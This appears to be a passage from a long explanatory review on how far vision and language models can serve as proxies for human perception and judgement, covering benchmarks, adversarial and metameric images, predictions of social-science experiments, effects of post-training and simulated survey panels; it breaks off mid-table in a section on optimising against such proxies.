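Most of these experiments used pictures that people find hard, but the strongest models of late 2026 also fail on pictures that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that take people about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Many of the questions are about images, and the rest are text only.

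The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would do so for 92.4% of the groups, and the five averaged 86%. About half of the shortfall across all the models came from questions that a model answered correctly on only some tries, which is a reason to ask a model each question more than once when using it as a proxy.

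Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

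People and models found different kinds of questions hard. On the 315 questions from which the final set came, people were least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on mathematics and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

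The way the researchers chose the questions probably exaggerates this contrast. They kept only questions that at least one model got wrong at least once. In subjects where models are strong, they would have had to write trickier questions, which more people would also get wrong. Still, they did find simple counting questions that a model gets wrong. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) also selected questions that were easy for people and hard for models, so a low score on it can't show how often models fail on ordinary pictures.

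*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between models and people on intuitive visual reasoning. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. The same model scored 96.8% on *Humanity's First Exam* with a single try at the questions, so a model's accuracy depends on the test.

A model that recognises shapes better than readers do will miss their mistakes, while one that loses track of overlapping objects or misjudges where an arrow points will flag diagrams that readers find clear. A designer also could not identify the cases where a model is a safe proxy by looking for pictures on which people agree. Among the final questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, models correctly answered 89% of those that all four human testers had solved and 93% of those that only three had solved.

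## Does the similarity hold on images unlike those tested?

A designer with a new kind of chart has no human answers to compare with the model's. A proxy would save the most work here, but past agreement is also the weakest guide. Agreement with people should survive a change of images if good models converge on human perception, and break down if they rely on cues that merely accompany the right answer in familiar images. Training on human judgements helps only if what the model learned carries over to new pictures, and someone who just wants a validated tool needs to know which images a single validation covers.

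### Comparing images by how hard people find them

Researchers usually call an image unusual if it differs from a model's training data. That definition doesn't work for people, because nobody can list everything a person has seen. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* instead grades distorted images by how much the distortion hurts human recognition. The researchers took photographs from model-vs-human with 14 kinds of distortion, most of them at several strengths, and gave each combination a score:

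difficulty = (L − L₀) / s

L is people's average accuracy on the distorted photographs, L₀ is their average on undistorted ones, and s is the standard deviation of the undistorted values. All three are in log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)) for accuracy a, which spreads out accuracies close to 100%. L₀ was 2.14, or about 89% correct, and s was 0.28. If a distortion cuts accuracy to 70%, L is 0.85 and the distortion's difficulty is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6.

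The images fell into four groups by score, from those with little or no distortion to those so distorted that people were guessing. The researchers left the last group out of the comparison with models. People's patterns of error depended much more on the difficulty group than on the kind of distortion, which is a good reason to compare models at matched difficulty instead of averaging over all distortion strengths.

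They then tested 31 models. For each one, they averaged error consistency (κ) and misclassification agreement with people, and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, although the transformers were usually more accurate on undistorted photographs. Under severe distortion, the order reversed: the transformers were about as human-like as the vision-language models, while the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero on blurred and noisy images. At both levels, every model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

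A designer who picked a proxy using slightly degraded images could therefore end up with one that fails on badly degraded ones. The explanation is less certain. The scale equates difficulty for people, not for models, and a network that can only guess has a κ of about 0 however it processes images, so some of the convolutional networks' sharp drop in κ may be a loss of accuracy. Most of the other models had also learned from far fewer images than the vision-language models, so language may not be what helped. The models were mostly of the CLIP generation or older, and only four people judged each distortion.

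Models trained on much of the web have probably already encountered blur and noise, so *LAION-C* (2025) introduces new distortions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) laid geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished categories. Six people still named more than 93% of the objects at every strength, but many models' accuracy dropped sharply even at the weakest. The researchers had chosen this pattern because it fooled some of the models most often, so the result shows how badly a model can fail on pictures that people find easy, but not how often.

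### Images that make two models disagree

A distortion exposes a difference between a model and people only if it affects something they treat differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed deliberately searching for images that expose such differences. They give the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. Ordinary photographs would not reveal that the network relies on these traces.

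A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently place in different categories. If model A sees a 7 and model B sees a 3, the image's score is essentially the lower of their two confidences:

controversy = min [ p_A(7), p_B(3) ]

If model A gives 95% to the 7 and model B gives 80% to the 3, the score is 0.80, the lower of the two. The target was at least 0.75. A person can't agree with both models, so each answer counts against at least one of them.

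In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 820 images, 720 of them controversial among nine models of handwritten digits. In the second, 60 people in two groups did the same for small colour images of ten kinds of object. Each group saw 420 controversial images, made with seven models, and 60 ordinary photographs. Many of the images that divided two standard classifiers looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both as models of human perception. The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images look like as well as how to label them. One was the kind of network that Chang Ortega and colleagues later used to compare training objectives. Even the best models predicted a person's ratings less well than other people's ratings did.

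In the second experiment, a standard classifier ranked first on the ordinary photographs alone but only fourth on the full set. Someone who chose a proxy by its results on ordinary photographs would have picked the wrong one for strange images.

Those tests used small models and simple pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with four strong ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist adversarial changes. They made 1,008 pictures, using an image generator to keep them recognisable. For each picture, one classifier chose one category (such as lion) and another classifier chose a different one (such as race car). Ten people judged each picture, choosing between those two categories with no time limit.

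The majority answer of other people predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The four classifiers' answers did so 49% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Their scores had to average about 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each picture always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with any given person. The result is still informative because none of the four scored much higher than the others. If one had classified the pictures as people do, it would have scored about 85% and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

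Results from 17 other robust networks, which the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures, give a better estimate of the gap. These networks agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the networks were a little over halfway from chance to the human level. The pictures were still ones on which networks of this kind disagree, so the gap could well be smaller on a designer's own images.

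### Images that a model cannot tell apart

A screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture is physically different from the light from a lemon, but it has the same effect on the eye, so people see the same colour. Vision scientists call such matches metamers. Metamers show which physical differences a visual system does not detect, and scientists used them to work out that human colour vision depends on three kinds of sensor.

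In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks. For a given photograph and stage of a network, they produced another image that caused nearly the same activity at that stage but was otherwise unconstrained. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the photographed object in the new image.

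About twenty people took part in each experiment and sorted the images into 16 categories. They could recognise the metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the photographs, but did little better than chance with those from the last stages. Many of the last-stage metamers looked like noise, yet the network still gave them the same label as the photograph. The result was similar for all ten standard networks, including five trained on larger datasets, and for self-supervised networks. It was also similar for sounds, which were tested with two networks that recognise spoken words.

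Training on repainted photographs, which had made networks rely more on shape, did not make the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise. A network can therefore respond more like people in the cue-conflict experiment while ignoring differences that are obvious to them. Training against adversarial changes did make metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs.

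Other networks generally couldn't recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers either. When they could, people usually could as well. Each network seems to ignore some things that neither people nor other networks ignore. This limits the evidence for convergence, which came from ordinary pictures and captions, because two networks can arrange those similarly and still differ on other images.

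Across 26 networks, robustness to distorted photographs on model-vs-human did not predict how well people recognised the metamers (the correlation was −0.17, not significantly different from zero). Feather and colleagues point out that passing the metamer test would prove little by itself, because a model that copied its input would pass.

Feather and colleagues also consider whether each person might have private metamers that no one else would recognise. Nobody can check, because no method reads out a person's internal representations in enough detail. They reply that some changes to networks reduced the problem, so it isn't an unavoidable feature of recognition. This shows that the problem can be smaller in some recognition systems, but not that people don't have it.

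The practical risk for designers is smaller than the images suggest, because they won't use a model to evaluate a page of noise. But two designs could still differ in a way that readers notice and the model doesn't detect. The risk grows if someone keeps altering a design to raise a model's score.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable to people. Combining convolutional networks helped, in that people could recognise images that were metamers for several of them at once, presumably because the networks' separate blind spots cancel out. Combining vision transformers worked less well. Metamers for several robust transformers looked natural but were still hard to recognise.

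Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured people's metamers directly. People saw an original image and an altered one for a fifth of a second each, then said which matched a third. A program adjusted the alteration after each answer to find the smallest one people could notice. The alterations were based on the features of a robust ResNet-50, and people were less sensitive to changes in its early features than in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well in early processing, whereas Feather and colleagues found the worst mismatch at the end of processing. The two findings are compatible because noticing a difference and recognising an object are different tasks. The newer conclusion also depends on treating a change in early features as equal to a change of the same size in late ones.

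### Small changes that mislead people too

Some of the adversarial changes to images that fool networks also affect people. Adversarial images were long the standard example of how the two differ, because people still see the same object, perhaps with a little noise.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs altered to fool neural networks. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and people had to choose between two categories, such as spider and snake. As a control, the researchers added the same pattern of changes upside down, which kept the changes the same size but had almost no effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up.

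Participants also saw some pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane when the options were cat and dog. They tended to choose the category that the changes to the picture favoured, so the changes were not just making the pictures harder to see. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a small effect even without a time limit. They showed people two versions of one photograph, altered towards different categories, and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. The experiment with the strictest control had 389 participants. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A network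 that the researchers hadn't used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

Across hundreds of people, 52% is reliably above chance. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that networks and people are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, networks aren't just responding to meaningless noise. But a proxy must match both the size and direction of an effect, and here a strong preference in the network went with an almost even split among people.

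Researchers had already disputed how much people and networks agree on adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could anticipate the labels networks would give to many kinds of these images, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment avoids part of this objection, because both pictures in a pair came from the same photograph and people gave different answers about the same pair when the question changed.

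Image changes guided by robust networks can have a far larger effect on what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks to guide changes to photographs of nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. The changes were visible but much smaller than the usual difference between two photographs. People still saw the original animal when a standard network guided the changes, but about 90% of their answers no longer named it when a robust network did. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The method worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55%).

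This is some of the strongest evidence that a network's similarity to people can extend to new images. The researchers made the changes without using any human responses, and the network still predicted what people would report seeing. The match was incomplete, since the changes had to be about twice as strong for people as for a similar network.

The robust networks in Reznik and colleagues' study seem to show the opposite, but the two experiments tested different things. Gaziv and colleagues pushed each picture well into a new category, which a network can do if its representation of a dog, for example, roughly matches a person's. Reznik and colleagues looked for pictures on which networks disagree, where a rough match isn't enough. A designer could trust such a network more to confirm that an icon clearly looks like a dog than to predict which of two animals an ambiguous icon will suggest.

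### Shapes that only people see

Some pictures lead people to see things that aren't there. When three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, mark the corners of a triangle, most people see a bright triangle with clear edges, although no lines join the corners. Logos and icons often rely on viewers to complete an outline in this way.

In *Seeing What Is Not There*, Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2026) trained versions of a network to outline ordinary geometric shapes, then tested them on 10,000 illusions of this type. The best version, which had also learned to complete shapes partly hidden behind others, detected 27.8% of the illusory shapes, compared with about 96% of real ones. It detected 62% of illusory hexagons but only about 5% of triangles and 4% of squares, the shapes that most earlier studies used. That may be one reason those studies often found little or no effect.

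When the researchers kept the part of the network that had learned from natural photographs unchanged, the overall figure rose to 62%. The ability therefore seems to come partly from experience with photographs, and more training on simple shapes can weaken it. The researchers tested no people and relied on published accounts of what people see, so the study shows that networks can detect illusory shapes but not how closely they match human perception. The network is also a poor guide to current vision-language models because it was an older design that learned to trace outlines.

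*GestaltBench* (2026) compares such models with people on pictures that require the viewer to combine local details into a whole. On the same 60 items, people named 66.7% of the targets and none of the three models tested exceeded 30%, so most of the models' failures can't be ones that people share. Prompts that told the models to look for something helped, but the hardest kinds of item remained difficult.

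Models may contain more of the necessary information than their answers show. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether 25 vision transformers, including the recent DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, represent which parts of a picture belong to an object and which to the background. Small classifiers trained on the models' representations did well for many of the models, even on images with altered textures, so those representations must include information about shape. However, a model won't necessarily use this information when answering a question.

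### Testing a proxy on new images

Someone with a new set of images can use the same approach as these experiments without making any strange pictures. Suppose a designer has 1,000 new icons and two candidate models, and the models name 80 of the icons differently. Showing those 80 to people is the quickest way to choose between the models, because each answer counts against at least one of them. Golan and colleagues note that researchers can search existing collections for such controversial images.

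The other 920 icons need checking too, since models often share mistakes that people don't make. The designer could pick 60 of them at random and compare the chosen model's answer for each with the most common human answer. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a model that was wrong on 5% of the icons would still get all 60 right about one time in twenty.

Several people should judge each icon, so that the designer can see how well they agree. If they disagree, a mismatch with the model means little. The sample should also cover the conditions in which readers will meet the icons, such as small sizes and poor screens, because the model that is most human-like under mild distortion may not be under severe distortion. The designer can leave out conditions in which people are only guessing.

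People and models should do the same task. *LAION-C* is a useful example. Its 19 participants sat at a fixed distance from the same screen, saw each image for 2.5 seconds, and chose from a fixed list of 16 categories after some practice. But a designer whose readers will study a page for a minute should give participants that long to view it.

Finally, the designer can run a controlled experiment on a few icons, for example by adding a gap to each outline. If the model no longer recognizes the shape but people still do, the designer knows to test icons with broken outlines on people.

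## Can language models stand in for people's judgements?

A designer may know that readers will recognise an icon but not whether they will trust it, prefer it to another or click on it. Language models are the usual proxy for these judgements and choices. They can reproduce some sensory judgements, such as which colours look alike, from text alone. Choices raise a new difficulty, because developers train assistants to avoid the bad choices that people often make.

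### Predicting the results of experiments

The best case for language models comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to different groups and compare the groups' answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-4 on 70 of these experiments, with 476 effects and 105,165 American participants. GPT-4 predicted how people of various descriptions would answer after reading each message, and the difference between the simulated groups' average answers was the predicted effect. These predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation stayed high for experiments that hadn't been published or posted online by GPT-4's training data cutoff, so memorised results can't explain it.

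GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects were. Bickley, an economics researcher at QUT in Australia, notes in a commentary on the later version in *Nature* that the predicted effects were about twice the real ones. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Those predictions would be fine for choosing the best message, but a researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit far too few participants, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many.

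Other tests also found good average results with weak spots:

- Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, study, compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results and those of 119 experts at 0.87, but GPT-3.5 managed only 0.07.
- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78% accuracy on 276 experiments in real-life settings. Accuracy was lower on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.
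- In Cui and colleagues' replications of psychology experiments, according to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a warning label helps novices but not experts.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used three foreign-policy experiments to test whether a model could also predict what people decide after discussion. One described the same response to an epidemic in terms of lives saved or lives lost, another varied the number of deaths in a military incident that might have been an accident, and the third attributed the same proposal to different sides. Given participants' survey answers, GPT-4o correctly predicted all three results for people deciding alone. For groups of equals and groups with a leader,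 it got the direction right in five of six comparisons.

Random guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so the group result is only mildly encouraging. GPT-4o may also have seen the material in training, because the human experiments appeared in 2022, before its release, and the epidemic question is a version of one of psychology's best-known problems. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide which treatments to test on people.

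### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

All of these tests used models post-trained as assistants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz and colleagues, who also built Centaur, tested whether that was a good choice. Their dataset, Psych-201, combines records of experiments that researchers contributed in response to a public call. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many participants as Centaur's training data.

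Each record is a written transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, people press a key to say whether a string of letters is an English word. In the published example, a participant rejected "seaplane", which is a word. A model scores well on that response if it gave the wrong key a high probability, because the task is to predict what the person chose.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from three open families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with post-trained versions of the same models. They scored each model by its loss, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means a better prediction. For each experiment, they then calculated an effect size called Cohen's d:

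d = (average loss of post-trained model − average loss of base model) / standard deviation of the losses

Suppose the base model's average loss is 0.60, the post-trained model's is 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.27. Then d is 0.03 / 0.27, or about 0.11, and the typical probability given to a person's response falls from about 55% to 53%.

That was the average d for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests. The average was 0.14 for reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to accept images. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these average effects are very small. They are also consistent, since the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

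The gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew in newer models. In Qwen, it rose from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the instruction-tuned models may not have become worse in absolute terms, but they fell further behind their base models.

These figures may understate the problem for ordinary users. Binz and colleagues gave the models the transcripts as plain text because every model family did worse with the formatting that normally marks a conversation with an assistant. Chatbots always apply that formatting to users' questions. Users also can't usually switch to a base model, since developers of the leading commercial models don't release theirs. The most human-like open model in the study was the 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, but the latest Qwen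 generations have no base release that large.

### More than overconfidence

Post-trained models tend to favour one answer strongly, which could in principle explain their higher loss. If 70% of people choose a blue button over a green one, a model that gives blue a 95% probability has a higher loss than one that gives it 70%.

Both models still give blue the highest probability, so both predict 70% of people correctly. If overconfidence were the only problem, post-training would raise the loss but leave accuracy unchanged. Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of options, and found that post-trained models were also less accurate. Post-training must sometimes have changed which answer the models gave the highest probability.

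This rules out overconfidence as the whole explanation, though overconfidence may still account for much of the gap. Researchers could test this by making every model's probabilities equally spread out before comparing them, as Avitan and Golan did with vision networks.

The gap was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language because they learned to predict human text, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites the rules of thumb people rely on.

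Centaur is evidence that further training need not have this effect. Its developers trained a base model further on people's choices, and it then predicted people better than the base model did on tasks absent from its training data. The average d was 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies the model had not seen, fine-tuning brought its predictions 26% closer to the distribution of people's answers.

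### When people follow the norm

Post-training doesn't always make predictions worse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, in which people did things like divide a sum of money or decide whether to believe a seller who might be lying.

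For each decision, the researchers gave the models the rules and the history of the game so far, and read off the probability of each possible move. The version whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison. They then repeated the test on games with only one round and on choices between two lotteries. The table shows how often each version won, leaving out pairs in which neither version predicted people's decisions reasonably well.

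| Decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of multi-round game, all rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation over a price, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Many of the models come from the same families, so they are not independent. Qwen models alone account for 97 of the 235 multi-round comparisons. But base models did better in most comparisons within each of the seven largest families. The gap in correlation could also be large. In bargaining, it was typically 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest.

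Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing what people ought to do from what they do. People often choose roughly as game theory recommends in a single round, but over several rounds they bluff, retaliate and reward past kindness. Raters who judge an assistant's answers tend to approve of fair and cooperative ones, so post-training pushes a model towards behaviour that people endorse.

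The mathematics of a common training method shows how this can happen. If training rewards approved answers but penalises moving too far from the base model, the best attainable model gives each answer x the probability

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability, r is the reward and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a base model assigns a 60% probability to accepting an insulting offer and 40% to rejecting it out of spite. If accepting earns one more unit of reward than rejecting and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of acceptance by e², or about 7.4. The probability of rejection falls from 40% to about 8%, although the people the model is supposed to predict haven't changed.

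This calculation assumes that the reward applies directly to moves in a game. In practice, developers reward the answers an assistant gives to users, and nobody has traced how that changes its predictions of other people. The one-round results make it unlikely that post-training damages models in general, because a damaged model should have lost there too.

The lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse in every field, including risky choices. But the lottery result is a correlation, which doesn't penalise a model for probabilities that are too extreme overall, while Binz and colleagues measured loss, which does. Psych-201 transcripts also include the person's earlier choices, so most of the responses resemble the later rounds of a game. Perhaps base models are better at continuing the record of a particular person, while post-trained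 models are better at answering a question from scratch.

That would fit GPT-4's success with survey experiments, where the simulated people had no history. It would also be good news for a designer who asks a chatbot one question about a new layout. But it can't be the full explanation, because in a study by Suh and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, post-trained models were far worse than base models at predicting opinions when given no examples.

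### What a simulated panel leaves out

A designer who simulates a hundred readers may get a hundred nearly identical answers. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) described this problem in GPT-3.5, and it persists. Smith reports that synthetic survey respondents make some answers look nearly universal. If 30% of real readers misunderstand a label and every simulated reader gives the most common interpretation, the panel will show no misunderstandings, even with a thousand simulated readers instead of a hundred.

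Too little variation also distorts comparisons between designs. Researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, as in Cohen's d. If the standard deviation of simulated answers is half that of people's answers, the effect will look twice as large even if both averages are correct.

Language models predict some groups' responses less accurately than others'. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that errors in Pew's synthetic surveys were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. These results agree on race but conflict on party, so a designer can't rely on a general list of badly represented groups. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes predictions of field experiments that were less accurate for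 studies about gender or conducted outside the West.

A model may also have read about the experiment it is supposed to predict. Textbooks often cover one-round games, which may be partly why post-trained models predict them well. A model can reproduce a famous bias from memory, but it can't have read about the mistakes people will make with a chart that doesn't exist yet. A good record on classic experiments could therefore make a proxy look more useful to a designer than it is. GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments is more reassuring, though those experiments mostly used ordinary survey questions about messages.

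Finally, an assistant's mistakes are a poor guide to people's, because training can remove the errors a designer is looking for and add others. Binz and colleagues cite several studies in which early language models made human-like reasoning mistakes that later assistants mostly didn't. Shapira and colleagues cite other work in which instruction tuning introduced biases that base models lacked.

Changing the prompt doesn't seem to solve this. Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, or to play someone naive, selfish or emotional. Base models still predicted people better in at least 92% of the comparisons with each of these prompts. But they are awkward to use because they were much more sensitive to format. When the researchers replaced a structured answer format with looser wording, the probability that base models gave to any valid decision fell from about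 90% to below 10%.

### Describing the person to the model

An obvious way to try to make a model's answers less uniform is to tell it more about each person. Binz and colleagues began each transcript with a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This hardly affected predictions of individual responses, with effects ranging from d = 0.02 in favour of the interview to d = 0.02 against it. The effect was no larger in studies of child development, where age is known to make a difference.

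The test was demanding because the transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices. If a transcript shows someone making fifty risky bets, adding that the person is 35 may help the model little. A description could be more useful when the model has no other information about the person.

Peng and colleagues tested how well digital twins, language models set up to answer as particular people, could predict those people's answers in new studies. Twins built from all of a person's earlier answers were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. However, the correlation between twins' and people's answers rose from 0.08 with no personal information to 0.15 with demographics and 0.20 with all the earlier answers, so the extra detail gave the model a little more information about individuals.

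Simulations matched people considerably better in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026, to simulate each person. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the information the model received, so that it couldn't copy the answers.

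The researchers tested the simulations on questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. Two weeks later, they asked the participants the same questions again.

| Source of the prediction | Share of a person's answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
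| Simulation from a self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulating people from their demographics was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's agreement with themselves. The researchers also fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% with the interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% with demographics instead.

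These results are much stronger than those of Peng and colleagues, probably because the tasks differed as well as the models. The survey questions covered lasting attitudes, which a two-hour conversation about someone's life is likely to reveal, whereas Peng and colleagues tested their twins on a wider range of tasks, including new ones. The economic games in Park and colleagues' study also suggest that the task matters. Extra information about people helped to predict their attitudes but not how they would play the games, where the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for people repeating the games themselves.

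A designer would rarely have such detailed information about readers. Interviewing them for two hours to simulate their reaction to a chart makes little sense when the designer could show them the chart.

### Are averages safer than individuals?

Supporters of simulated panels can concede that the models predict individuals poorly and still defend the models' averages. Designers seldom need to know what a particular reader will do, and if a model overestimates one reader's interest and underestimates another's, the errors cancel in the average.

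Individual errors cancel in an average only if they fall in different directions. All the simulated readers come from the same model, so they may share an error that adding more readers will not remove. The average answers of Peng and colleagues' twins differed significantly from people's on 105 of 164 outcomes. Pew's synthetic surveys also estimated public opinion poorly, even though an overall opinion figure is the kind of average in which individual errors are supposed to cancel.

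Park and colleagues' study allows a more direct test, because it measured both averages and individual responses for the same people. Simulations based on demographics gave biased averages. Adding the interviews and surveys removed about half of that bias, 57% of the missing variation, and 46% (plausibly anywhere from 27% to 73%) of the exaggeration of experimental effects. The averages improved when the simulated individuals did, so their accuracy didn't come only from individual errors cancelling out. In the economic games, the simulations' averages were too close to what a player interested only in money would choose, and the extra information didn't reliably change that.

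Language models estimate differences between average ratings more reliably than the averages themselves. If a model rates every message one point too high, subtracting one rating from another removes the error. This is probably why GPT-4 could rank messages well in survey experiments while other simulations misjudged overall opinion. A designer could reasonably use a model to choose which five of thirty headlines to test with readers, but not to estimate what percentage of readers will believe a given headline.

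However, subtraction doesn't remove errors that differ between the options, such as when a model rates blue charts too high and red ones too low. Post-training makes these errors more likely when one option appeals to judgement and the other to habit or spite.

Recht (2026) raises a different objection in *Frontiers in Making up People*. He distinguishes forecasting an outcome, such as how many votes a candidate will receive, from measuring something less definite, such as how many people would vote for that candidate today. A forecaster doesn't need to talk to anyone, because the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. A poll has no such later check, so replacing its respondents with a model removes the only contact with the people whose opinions the poll is meant to measure.

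By that standard, predicting how many readers will click a button is legitimate as long as someone later counts the clicks, but a claim that readers find a design trustworthy needs answers from readers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise treats simulated participants as unreliable substitutes for people, and uses simulated answers only alongside human data.

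## What happens when a system is optimised against a model of human judgement?

Suppose a designer scores thirty headlines with a language model and prints the one with the highest score. That headline may have scored well because readers would like it, or because the model overrates it. The more headlines the designer scores, the more the model is likely to overrate the top one. Developers of image generators and assistants do the same on a much larger scale when they adjust a system over thousands of steps to raise its score.

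### Why the top-ranked candidate disappoints

Suppose a designer has ten icons. Each icon's human score is the average rating out of 10 that a large panel would give it, and its proxy score is the human score plus the proxy's error.

| Icon | Human score | Proxy's error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| C | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| D | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| F | 5 | −1 | 4 |
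| G | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| H | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| I | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| J | 3 | −1 | 2 |

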